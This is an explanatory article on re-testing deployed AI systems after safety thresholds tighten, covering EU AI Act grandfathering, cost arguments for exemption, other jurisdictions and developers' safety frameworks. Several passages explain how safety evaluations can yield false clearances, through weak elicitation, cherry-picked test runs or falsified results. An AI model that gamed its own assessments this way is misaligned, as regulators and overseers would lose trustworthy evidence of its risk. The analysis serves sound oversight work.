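# Re-testing deployed AI systems after safety thresholds are tightened

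## What re-testing a deployed AI system involves

Re-testing a deployed AI system means assessing it again, while people are using it, because a safety rule has become stricter since its release. The rule may come from a legislature, a regulator or the company that built the system. Much of the writing on how to treat existing products under new rules is about older industries, especially how American air-pollution law treats them.

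In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI system that answers patients' questions about medicines, and the regulator allows at most 1% of its answers to be dangerous. In the test before release, the system gives three dangerous answers to 1,000 questions, a rate of 0.3%, and passes. Two years later, the regulator lowers the limit to 0.1%. By then, 200 hospitals rely on the system in their daily work, and some have reassigned the staff who used to take the calls. Based on the old result, the system probably exceeds the new limit, but 1,000 questions are too few to measure such a low rate reliably. The regulator has to decide whether the system may stay in use and what evidence to base that decision on.

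The 1% and 0.1% limits are thresholds, meaning stated limits on capability, risk, failure rate or training compute (the computation used to build a model) beyond which further duties or restrictions apply. A re-test is a new assessment, against the current threshold, of a system already in use. The company in the example is the provider, or developer, the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market. The hospitals are deployers, organisations that use the system in their own work. Whoever runs or certifies the test is the assessor, which may be the provider, a hired auditor or a public body. If the regulator lets the system stay in use under the 1% limit, temporarily or permanently, the system becomes a grandfathered system.

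Some thresholds concern what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon, rather than how often it errs. Testing against such a threshold depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out the model's full capabilities. Too little elicitation makes the model look weak and therefore safe. Providers also add safeguards (filters, monitoring and limits on access), so an assessor has to be clear whether the result describes the model with or without them. A false clearance is a passing result for a system that exceeds the threshold. Gaming means shaping what the assessor tests or reports so that the result looks better than the system's real performance.

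### What can become stricter

People use "stricter threshold" loosely for any of four changes, and each affects the old test results differently. If the numerical limit falls, as in the example, the old data are still relevant and the assessor may only need to collect more. A new testing method makes the old results less useful. Suppose the limit stays at 1% but the assessor must now use questions from confused or hostile patients. The old 0.3% measured something else, and the true rate under the new method could be anything. A legislature may also create a new legal duty, such as keeping records of dangerous answers, and the old test provides no evidence of whether the system meets it. Or it may extend the law to more systems. A newly covered system may never have been officially tested, in which case the "re-test" is its first official test.

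Developers also loosen thresholds, sometimes by changing only a few words. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, compares earlier and later versions of these documents. One threshold for accelerating AI research originally covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up development substantially, but the later version says only "has been used". On its face, the new wording excludes a model that could have this effect but has not yet had it, so a re-test against the current threshold may be less strict than one against the earlier version.

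### Four ways to treat existing systems

A regulator can exempt existing systems permanently. The EU's AI Act does this for many systems in uses it classes as high-risk, unless their design changes significantly.

It can instead set a grace period, after which old systems must meet the new rule. The EU's amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets a short one. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text and were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply with one of the Act's transparency duties.

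Under trigger-based re-testing, an assessor tests a system again only after a particular event. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for AI certificates that software can read and check, treats permission to operate as a continuing state. An authority could suspend or revoke a certificate if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators updated the threshold. The choice of trigger matters because only the last of these would apply to the medicines system, which is unchanged and has had no known accident.

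The remaining option is to re-test every system at once. This leaves no gap in coverage, but every provider needs an assessor in the same months, and rushed tests may be poor. The EU regulation comes close to this approach with its new ban on systems that produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to both old and new systems from 2 December 2026. It covers systems whose design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless they have adequate safeguards. Providers of existing image generators therefore have good reason to check before that date whether their safeguards work.

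### The case for exemption

Owners of existing products made their plans under the old rule. When the US Congress tightened air-pollution law in 1977, it exempted existing plants. According to Hsu (2006), the reasoning at the time was that a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that pollution controls were cheaper to install during construction. The European Commission's *Recital 177*, part of the AI Act's official statement of reasons, justifies the Act's exemption as a way to provide legal certainty, give operators time to adapt, and maintain continuity in the use of AI systems. Firms also cannot easily insure against a change in the law, because it affects many of them at once. In *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, Shavell (2014) argues that lawmakers should therefore generally soften new standards.

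The most exact version of the argument is about cost. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, points out that an owner who met the old rule has already removed part of the danger. Forcing a change costs the full price of the new precaution and gains only the difference between new and old. In his worked example a safety device leaves a 7% chance of an accident. If the accident would do $700,000 of harm, the best new device costs $20,000 and brings the chance down to 5%, which saves 2% of $700,000, or $14,000. Society does better to leave the old device in place. A new entrant with no device at all should still buy the better one. Small changes in the figures reverse the answer:

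| Situation | Net cost of changing | Expected harm avoided | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident would cost $700,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | Exempt |
| Same, but the old device needs $9,000 of upkeep | $11,000 | $14,000 | Change |
| Accident would cost $900,000; new device cuts the chance to 4% | $22,000 | $27,000 | Change |
| Same, with $8,000 of disruption during the switch | $30,000 | $27,000 | Exempt |
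| Same, but the owner is renovating anyway, so disruption costs $1,000 | $23,000 | $27,000 | Change |

The reason for ending an exemption when the owner modifies the product is that work is already under way and complying adds little cost (last row).

Shavell limits the argument to precautions that last. Where safety depends on repeated effort, such as inspecting a tank of toxic waste for leaks, this year's inspection costs the same whatever the owner did last year, and he finds no case for exemption. Retraining an AI model resembles replacing the device, so past investment may be a reason to excuse it, but running a test is much closer to inspecting the tank. The calculation also requires a figure for the harm avoided, which nobody has for the medicines system until someone measures how often it fails under current conditions. The cost argument can therefore justify excusing a provider from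 rebuilding a system, but it gives little reason to excuse the re-test. A regulator could re-test every system and then use the results to decide whether some of those that fail can stay in use for a while.

### The case against exemption

A product exempted from a new rule keeps doing the harm the rule was meant to stop. The standard example is American coal-fired power plants. *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), an essay by two critics of the exemption about their book on it, argues that sparing existing plants from federal limits on common pollutants did serious and lasting harm to public health.

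Exempting old equipment from a costly rule also makes that equipment more valuable, and Huber (2019) notes that owners may then keep using it for longer and put off buying cleaner replacements. In extreme cases, he adds, the result is more pollution than if the law had never changed. Ending the exemption when a plant is modified does not fully solve this, because it gives the owner a reason not to modify the plant. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, found that the Bush administration's policy encouraged some modernisation but discouraged other modernisation that would have gone ahead without it. Such a trigger can also be too loose. Shavell, who defends exemption in principle, calls the treatment of old power plants problematic because it lasted so long and let owners alter dirty plants significantly without losing their exemption.

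Rules that exempt existing products also give them an advantage over newcomers. Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation* explains the popularity of such rules partly by politics, because existing firms want barriers against competitors and legislators prefer to burden factories not yet built. Richard Revesz, a law professor and long-standing critic of these exemptions, said at a meeting reported by Harvey (2016) that exemption is in some ways a means "to buy the support of existing sources". An exemption granted in exchange for political support is not evidence that the old product is safe enough.

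The comparison with coal is limited because AI models usually go out of date much sooner than power stations, and an exempted risk may disappear with them. But a hospital choosing between the old medicines system and a more expensive one that meets the 0.1% limit has a reason to keep the old one, and the exemption allows it to.

### Three failures, and when dishonesty pays

A stricter threshold can fail to protect anyone in three ways, which call for different evidence and remedies. The system may never be re-tested, because the law exempts it or nobody enforces the law. The assessor may re-test it in good faith but badly. Or someone may falsify the results or report only the favorable ones.

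Suppose the medicines system fails 0.3% of the time, and the assessor again asks 1,000 questions and passes any system that gives no more than one dangerous answer. The system will pass by luck about one time in five, a false clearance that results from a poor test rather than dishonesty. Now suppose the provider runs the same test five times with fresh questions and reports only the best result. The chance of a pass rises to about two in three, and the report looks exactly like one from a provider that ran the test only once. Only the records of the other four runs would show the difference.

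A simple calculation shows when a provider stands to gain by falsifying. Let *G* be the profit it keeps by passing, *p* the chance that someone detects the falsification, and *F* the penalty. Falsifying pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose the medicines system earns €40 million a year, and failing the re-test honestly would take it off the market for a year. If the penalty for cheating is €100 million and the chance of detection is one in five, the expected penalty is €20 million, half of what the provider keeps by cheating. To remove the gain from cheating, the regulator must raise the chance of detection to 40% or the penalty to €200 million. If detection comes early enough to stop the year's sales as well, a chance of about 29% is enough.

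Real penalties may be smaller than the invented one. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026), the AI Act's provision on fines for providers of general-purpose models, caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also covers misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the cap is €30 million. A fine of that size would not by itself deter a company from seeking a profit of €40 million, even if detection were certain. Lawsuits and lost customers belong in *F* too, and many people would refuse to falsify a safety test regardless of the money. The formula shows where providers would be tempted to falsify a test, but it doesn't estimate how often they would do so. It also suggests that much of the pressure will fall on the choice of test, since a provider that picks an easy method within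 the rules keeps the same €40 million and risks no penalty.

The temptation to falsify results is usually stronger in a re-test than in a first test. Before release, failure means delay and further work. If that costs €10 million and the expected penalty for falsifying is €20 million, falsifying does not pay. After release, the same failure cuts off revenue that the provider already receives and may have promised to investors. Deployers also want the system to pass, because they would otherwise have to find a substitute.

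The burden of proof may also shift to the regulator. The Cato Institute's *Exorcists versus Gatekeepers Risk Regulation* contrasts two procedures in American law. The maker of a new product must get permission first, while the owner of an old one can carry on until the regulator sets a standard. The Manhattan Institute's *Who Will Protect Us from Our Protectors?*, which argues that regulators treat new products too harshly, gives the example of benzene, a chemical long in use. Workplace regulators must prove a "significant risk" before restricting exposure to benzene, whereas a company with a new bio-engineered pesticide must overcome a presumption against it. Under the same asymmetry, a doubtful re-test result that might have kept the medicines system off the market at the start may not be enough to remove it.

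Re-testing can also embarrass whoever approved the system. If only the limit has changed, a regulator can say that the system met the limit in force when it was approved. But a better test method may show that the system never met even the original 1% limit, and the official who must order that test may be the one who signed the first approval.

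## Which deployed systems a stricter law reaches

The EU's AI Act had to deal with systems that companies and public bodies were already using. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or marking exams. It is also high-risk if it is a product that needs outside safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, arrange human oversight, and show through a conformity assessment that it meets these and other requirements.

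Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending regulation of July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

### The exemption for high-risk systems

Under Article 111(2), in the amended text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Act applies to high-risk systems released before those dates only if, from the relevant date, they are "subject to significant changes in their designs". Without such changes, a company can keep using a recruitment tool released on 1 December 2027 indefinitely without a conformity assessment, while an identical tool released a day later needs one.

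The rules are stricter for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed the system. The European Commission gives public accountability as the reason. The deadline for AI components of the EU's own large databases, which cover matters such as visas and borders, is the end of 2030. Because the deadline depends on the intended user, a vendor that sells one recruitment tool to both supermarkets and city councils must make the councils' version comply by August 2030. The supermarkets could keep the old version if the vendor is willing to maintain both.

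The exemption also covers unsold units. Recital 39 of the amending regulation (an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties) applies the exemption to each "type and model" of system. If a provider lawfully put one unit on the market before the date, it may keep selling other units of the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design stays the same. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses, gives the same interpretation.

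A provider with a single customer in November 2027 could therefore sign up a thousand more in 2031. The argument that people made plans under the old rule does not apply to these later customers, who would choose the tool years after the stricter rule took effect.

The phrase "type and model" suits physical goods better than software. A manufacturer can identify an infusion pump by the model number on its label, but an online hiring tool may run as a single copy that serves every customer, and the vendor may change it every week. The recital gives no test for when a changed version is still the same model.

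### Systems that must comply by a fixed date

For other groups, the Act sets a deadline for old products whether or not they change. One group is general-purpose models, such as large language models, which developers can adapt to many uses. As published, the Act (European Union, 2024) gives providers of models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most of these providers must keep technical records, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

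Article 111(4) gives generators of synthetic content the short grace period described earlier, which covers only the duty to mark their output in a machine-readable form.

The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to AI systems however old they are, and Article 111(2) expressly leaves them intact. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists eight practices banned since February 2025, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth prohibition is the new one described earlier, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The bans cover use as well as sale, so an employer that had run emotion-recognition software on its staff since 2019 had to stop in 2025 unless one of the narrow exceptions applied.

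| Product | Released before | When the Act's duties reach it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system, Annex III | 2 December 2027 | After a significant change in design |
| High-risk system, Annex I | 2 August 2028 | After a significant change in design |
| Either of these, if intended for public authorities | Same dates | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
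| Generator of synthetic content (marking duty) | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| System used for a prohibited practice | Any date | From 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for the newest ban |

Two of these rules can apply to one product. If a hiring tool runs on a language model from 2024, the model's provider must comply by August 2027, but the tool remains exempt. The model's paperwork will not show whether the tool ranks older applicants unfairly, because that depends on how the vendor built and instructed the tool.

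### What counts as a significant change

The first two rows of the table depend on the term "significant changes", which the Act does not define. According to the recital that explains the exemption, the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification" and covers changes in intended purpose as well as design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, also treats substantial modification as the event that ends the exemption.

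The Act does define that term. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the definition in Article 3(23), which has two parts:

- the change happens after release, and the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment;
- the change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

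The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that make a system count as new and require a new conformity assessment.

The definition is awkward to apply to a grandfathered system, which never had an initial conformity assessment under the Act. A strict regulator could argue that the provider therefore foresaw no changes in the required sense, so any change affecting accuracy or bias ends the exemption. A provider could reply that a change cannot "affect" compliance with requirements that never applied to the system, and that Article 111(2) mentions only changes in design. The strict reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since hardly any technical change would count under the provider's reading. But the recital's phrase "equivalent in substance" leaves both arguments open.

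Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that the initial assessment is the reference point for judging later changes. Providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write it. Article 43(4) lets a provider describe in advance how a system will continue learning, and changes within those limits do not count as substantial. A grandfathered provider has no initial assessment to rely on. Schnurr finds that general-purpose systems also lack an assessed starting point.

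As of June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines. Schnurr suggests that they list changes that do and do not count, as the EU's guidance on medical-device software already does. He wants regulators to consider changes to the model as well as new tools and data sources, altered filters and changes in human oversight. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in a predictable and narrow test, but Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the paper's content, and his typology would cover quite a wide range of changes.

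A system can also become less safe when nobody has changed it. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second that uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The same score now describes a different group of patients, and the ward system may start to miss some who are deteriorating. If the ward system were grandfathered, it would keep its exemption under any reading of the rule, because its own design has not changed.

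### A hiring tool with monthly updates

Suppose a vendor releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and sells it to one retailer, which uses it to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The vendor updates the tool every month. From 2 December 2027, it must check whether each update is a significant change. Schnurr gives examples of changes to a similar tool that has already passed a conformity assessment. The table applies his examples to the vendor's tool, which is grandfathered.

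| Change after 2 December 2027 | Arguments on each side | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | Same kind of data, but results may shift between demographic groups | Unclear; probably exempt if results barely move |
| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | No new code or data, but different people get interviews | Unclear |
| Use for every job the retailer advertises | Same function, but many more people affected and new kinds of work | Unclear; depends on the stated purpose |
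| Replacement of the underlying language model | A routine upgrade for the vendor, but accuracy may change a lot | Exemption at serious risk |
| Use for promotions, with staff records and analysis of video recordings | New purpose, new data and a new function | Exemption very probably ends |

Small updates can add up. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of applicants over 50 at release, and each monthly retraining lowers that share by 0.3 percentage points. No single update looks important, but after two years the share is 22.8%, about a quarter lower. If the vendor compares each version with the previous month's, it will never find a significant change, but it probably will if it compares each version with the one in use on 2 December 2027. The second comparison fits Article 111(2) better, since the article refers to "changes", in the plural, from that date. Neither the article nor the recitals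 expressly settle which comparison applies.

The vendor may not control when the exemption ends. Developers of language models retire old versions, and a hiring tool built on a retired model has to move to another. That move could end the exemption, even though the model's developer has nothing to do with hiring.

A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version. If a retailer makes such a modification by adding video analysis, for example, the retailer takes on the conformity assessment. The original vendor must help by supplying technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. A retailer that assumed it was only a deployer may be poorly prepared for that role.

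Bringing a grandfathered tool into compliance may take considerable work once its exemption ends. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, its general guidance on product rules, a provider that modifies an approved product need not repeat tests on the parts that the change does not affect. This is little help with a grandfathered tool, which has no earlier tests under the Act to reuse. A vendor that finds a bias in 2029 may therefore hesitate to correct it, since a large enough correction could bring the whole tool under the Act. Owners of old power plants faced much the same choice when deciding whether to modernise them.

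The exemption's limits are also hard to enforce, because while it lasts, the Act's duties to register the system and keep technical documentation do not apply either. An authority that suspects a significant change may find no official record of the tool as it was in December 2027. A vendor that wants to rely on the exemption would be wise to keep a copy of that version and a log of every later change, because without them it cannot easily show that the system has not changed significantly.

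An old general-purpose system is not exempt if somebody puts it to a new, high-risk use. If a company licenses an existing chat assistant in 2028 and builds a tool on it that filters job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The case is less clear if personnel staff simply use the assistant to summarise and compare CVs but rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for such cases would turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

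### The dispute over the loophole

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" and "a weak spot" in the law. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported his remarks in April 2026, while the amending regulation was still under negotiation. Lagodinsky expected the timetable to create "an incentive to put things on the market" early, especially high-risk systems, because they carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system released before December 2027, for example, might remain outside the Act indefinitely.

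The final text kept the feature they objected to and enlarged its effect. The exemption originally covered systems released before the Act's general application date, 2 August 2026. The amendment moved this cut-off 16 months later for Annex III systems and two years later for Annex I systems. It only postponed the requirements for providers releasing systems after the new dates, but it permanently exempts systems that reach private customers between the old and new dates, unless their design changes significantly.

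Defenders of the exemption argue that it provides legal certainty and keeps existing systems in use. The delay also has a practical justification. A provider is presumed to comply if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical rules that European standards bodies write and the EU officially recognises. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law updated in October 2026, those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management and were still developing the rest. A vendor designing a hiring tool in early 2027 may therefore have no agreed method of testing it.

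That is a good reason to give the vendor more time, but not to exempt the old tool indefinitely. Once the standards exist, the vendor can test the old tool against them as it would a new one. Lawmakers also set a final date for systems sold to public authorities and for general-purpose models, so they evidently thought providers could bring old products into compliance. They could have given private users of hiring tools the same 2030 deadline.

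The predicted rush to release risky systems early is harder to assess. Neither Lagodinsky nor the campaigners who agreed with him offered figures on release dates, and the period has more than a year left. The exemption also loses value over time for a vendor that rushes out a poor tool, because the vendor has to leave the tool largely unchanged while competitors improve theirs. The incentive to rush is strongest for simple, stable products, such as a scoring formula that a bank or employer can use for ten years.

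Other laws still apply to an exempted system. The Act leaves data-protection, consumer-protection and product-safety law in place, and it allows member states to protect workers more strictly. If the hiring tool rejects an applicant because of her age, she can still bring a discrimination claim. But she would first have to suspect the tool of bias, whereas a conformity assessment is meant to find the bias before she applies. In its overview of the Act, the Commission calls existing legislation insufficient for the specific challenges of AI.

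### When the rules tighten again

Article 111(2) exempts systems released before the high-risk rules first apply, but nothing in its wording exempts a system released in 2029 from a rule adopted in 2030. The Commission can change parts of the Act through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and Article 7 lets it add new uses to Annex III this way. If it added a use in 2030, a system already deployed for that use would become high-risk. The system could be exempt only if it was released before December 2027 or if the delegated act included its own transitional rule.

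Article 51(3) gives the Commission a similar power over general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has capabilities that create "systemic risk", and the Commission can change that threshold as technology develops. If it lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^24, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations and released in 2026 would exceed it, even though nobody had altered the model. Under Article 52, the provider would have two weeks to notify the Commission and could argue that the model poses no such risk. If the Commission rejected that argument, the provider would have to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and reduce the risks it found.

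This is the clearest case in the Act where a stricter threshold alone could force a re-test of a released model. The provider would have some warning, because the Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. The Commission may also raise the threshold, and the presumption would then no longer apply to models that fell below it.

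A new technical standard has a weaker effect. Suppose in 2031 the standards bodies revise the method for testing hiring tools and require separate results for each age group. Vendors releasing new tools will have good reason to adopt it, since following the current standard gives them the presumption of compliance. But the change in the standard does not by itself require a new conformity assessment for a tool that passed under the old method in 2028, because the Act's definition of substantial modification refers to a change to the system. A regulator could still argue that the old tool no longer satisfies the Act's general requirements, which providers must meet in light of the state of the art, but it would have to make that case against the vendor.

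Some systems face a scheduled re-test. Where an independent body has certified a high-risk system, the certificate expires under Article 44 after at most five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems. The body can renew it only after assessing the system again. This catches gradual changes that no single update would reveal, and lets the assessor regularly apply newer methods. But few Annex III systems need a certificate. According to the amending regulation's recitals, independent assessors currently have a role in that annex only for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces.

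The hiring tool therefore has no certificate that could expire. Even if the vendor had released it in January 2028, too late for the exemption, the vendor would have carried out the conformity assessment itself. It would then have to monitor the tool in use but would need a new assessment only after a substantial modification, so the rules on significant change matter for new systems too.

### Other jurisdictions

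The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with frequent updates for longer than AI regulators have. Many AI medical devices reach the market through clearance, in which the FDA finds a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA regulations require a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use. New FDA guidance does not cancel an existing clearance. A 2022 change in the law also allows a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future updates and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, updates within it need no further application.

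The EU's rule on planned changes resembles this arrangement, but with an important difference for old products. The FDA can compare an update with a device that has already been through an official review, whereas the EU's grandfathered hiring tool may never have had one.

China relies more on the discretion of its authorities. Its 2023 Interim Measures require a generative AI service that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical document set out how to carry out the assessment and required providers to organise a new one themselves after an important update to the model. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has served this purpose since November 2025. GB/T marks a recommended standard, so it most directly affects services still seeking approval. For a service filed earlier, the next important update is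 an obvious time to apply the newer standard, but the regulator can act sooner because the Interim Measures also allow it to inspect services already in operation.

In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a model can pass the threshold after its release. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, so a model released in 2025 needs no report unless its developer substantially modifies it. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. California's threshold is harder to change than the EU's because the state department that reviews the definitions each year can only recommend changes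 to the legislature.

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework for their frontier models, follow it, and review it at least once a year. This duty applies regardless of when a model was released. The developer chooses the framework's thresholds and can tighten them without a change in the law. Whether an older model is then re-tested depends largely on what the developer wrote in the framework.

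## When developers reassess released models under their own frameworks

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each publish a safety framework for their most capable models. Each framework describes a few kinds of catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and sets thresholds for how much a model may contribute to one before the company must add safeguards. The companies wrote these frameworks mainly to decide whether a new model is ready for release, and the rules for models already in use are much less definite.

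A company can reassess a released model without testing it again, by comparing the old results with the new threshold and publishing a new conclusion. That may be enough if only the threshold has changed, but not if the old test was weak or used outdated methods. None of the four frameworks requires a company to run new tests on all its released models after it tightens a threshold.

### Whether a new threshold applies to old models

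Anthropic's policy comes closest to such a rule. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, which covers all models in public use on a chosen date, Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed each threshold. A threshold that changes just after one report should therefore apply to older models within about six months, even if the models themselves have not changed. But the company may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. It must document evaluations for each model but need not repeat them, so earlier test results can be enough to show that an older model satisfies a new threshold.

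Under version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, the company "may choose to reevaluate certain models" after a revision. The same revision tightened the primary standard for Meta's two upper risk ratings. A model used to meet that standard if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that it would be an essential factor. It now does so if it would "substantially contribute", meaning that it would be a material factor. For example, a model from 2025 might make it much cheaper to break into a large company's network, although skilled attackers could manage without it. That model might have avoided a high rating under the old standard, and only if Meta chooses to reevaluate it might it receive one under the new standard.

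Google also tightened its rules in April, when version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One threshold covers models that create a material risk of smaller chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks by people with low to medium resources. Google carries out a full capability assessment before it first releases a new model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. The framework describes risk management as continuing after deployment "as appropriate", so Google could assess an unchanged model from 2025 against the new tier, but no rule requires it to.

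The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise applied when a model or its use changed. Besides new frontier models, it covered updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability and existing models whose conditions of use had changed so much that the old reports no longer reasonably applied, for example because OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune them. It did not list a change in the threshold itself as a trigger.

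### What prompts a reassessment

Only Anthropic reassesses all its public models on a fixed schedule. Its earlier policies scheduled tests rather than reports. The 2023 version called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened this to six months of accumulated improvements to a model, or a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods), whichever came first. It said the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. In a review of its first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. The present schedule risks too little testing rather than rushed testing, because Anthropic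 can publish a report on time without testing its older models at all.

Developers have an important reason to reassess released models when elicitation improves, since a model may be more capable than anyone knew at release. Suppose a researcher publishes a prompting method that doubles an old model's success at finding software flaws. Meta would have to update its report promptly if the discovery materially altered its earlier assessment. Google's assessments "may be updated" in response to what it learns from monitoring models in use. Anthropic could wait until its next Risk Report to address the discovery, because its policy requires an earlier analysis only when it has a model that is significantly more capable, or poses significantly greater risks, than those it has already analysed.

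Meta gives a major incident as an example of an event that would require an update, and Google uses information about incidents in its monitoring. Anthropic's policy does not mention incidents among the reasons for an analysis between reports.

New tools can also make a model more dangerous. Meta publishes a new report when tools or other changes materially increase a released model's relevant capabilities, but it presumes that a model with smaller modifications keeps its old rating. A cybersecurity rating, for example, can go out of date this way. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the success rate over ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower and doesn't have to run harder tests.

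Suppose a model solves each challenge 12% of the time on a single attempt. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%, which is below the limit. If a new tool raises the single-attempt rate to 13%, the ten-attempt chance rises to just over 75%, and Meta would have to treat the model as high-risk until it had run the harder tests. A gain of one percentage point could easily look too small to matter, and Meta would discover that the model had crossed the limit only by running the test that it can skip under its presumption.

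At all four companies, insiders make the final decision. At Anthropic, those insiders are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body that can request an outside review of a report.

| Framework | Does a new threshold apply to released models? | Main reasons for reassessment | Who decides | What the company discloses |
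|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Yes, in the next Risk Report, but with no duty to test again | Three to six months pass; a much more capable model appears | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports, with some redactions |
| Meta, version 2 | If Meta chooses | More capable version; new tools; major incident; wider release | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Preparedness reports and updates |
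| Google, version 3.1 | No rule | Large gain in capability; evidence from monitoring | "Appropriate governance function" | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | No rule | Large gain in capability; major change in conditions of use | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Findings with major releases |

### The EU's Code of Practice

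The EU asks more of companies that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a provider a recognised way to show that it meets the AI Act's duties, which apply to older models from August 2027. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta declined. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable.

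The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident involving the model or a similar one, and a material improvement in evaluation methods. The new prompting method in the earlier example could therefore require a provider to reassess an unaltered model. The examples do not include a stricter threshold, but a provider would struggle to argue that the old explanation still held if the model exceeded the provider's new limit.

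Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than another model. The first exception exempts unchanged models from the regular check, although they are the most likely to have outdated tests. Updates to their reports then depend largely on whether the provider notices new evidence and admits that it matters.

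### Treating a model as similarly safe

The similarly-safe comparison lets a provider use what it knows about one model to reduce its work on another. The provider chooses a safe reference model, which must have been through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The provider must also know enough about the model's design and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

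The provider then compares the second model with the reference model, one risk at a time. The second model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- the provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm;
- it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- it has no known difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

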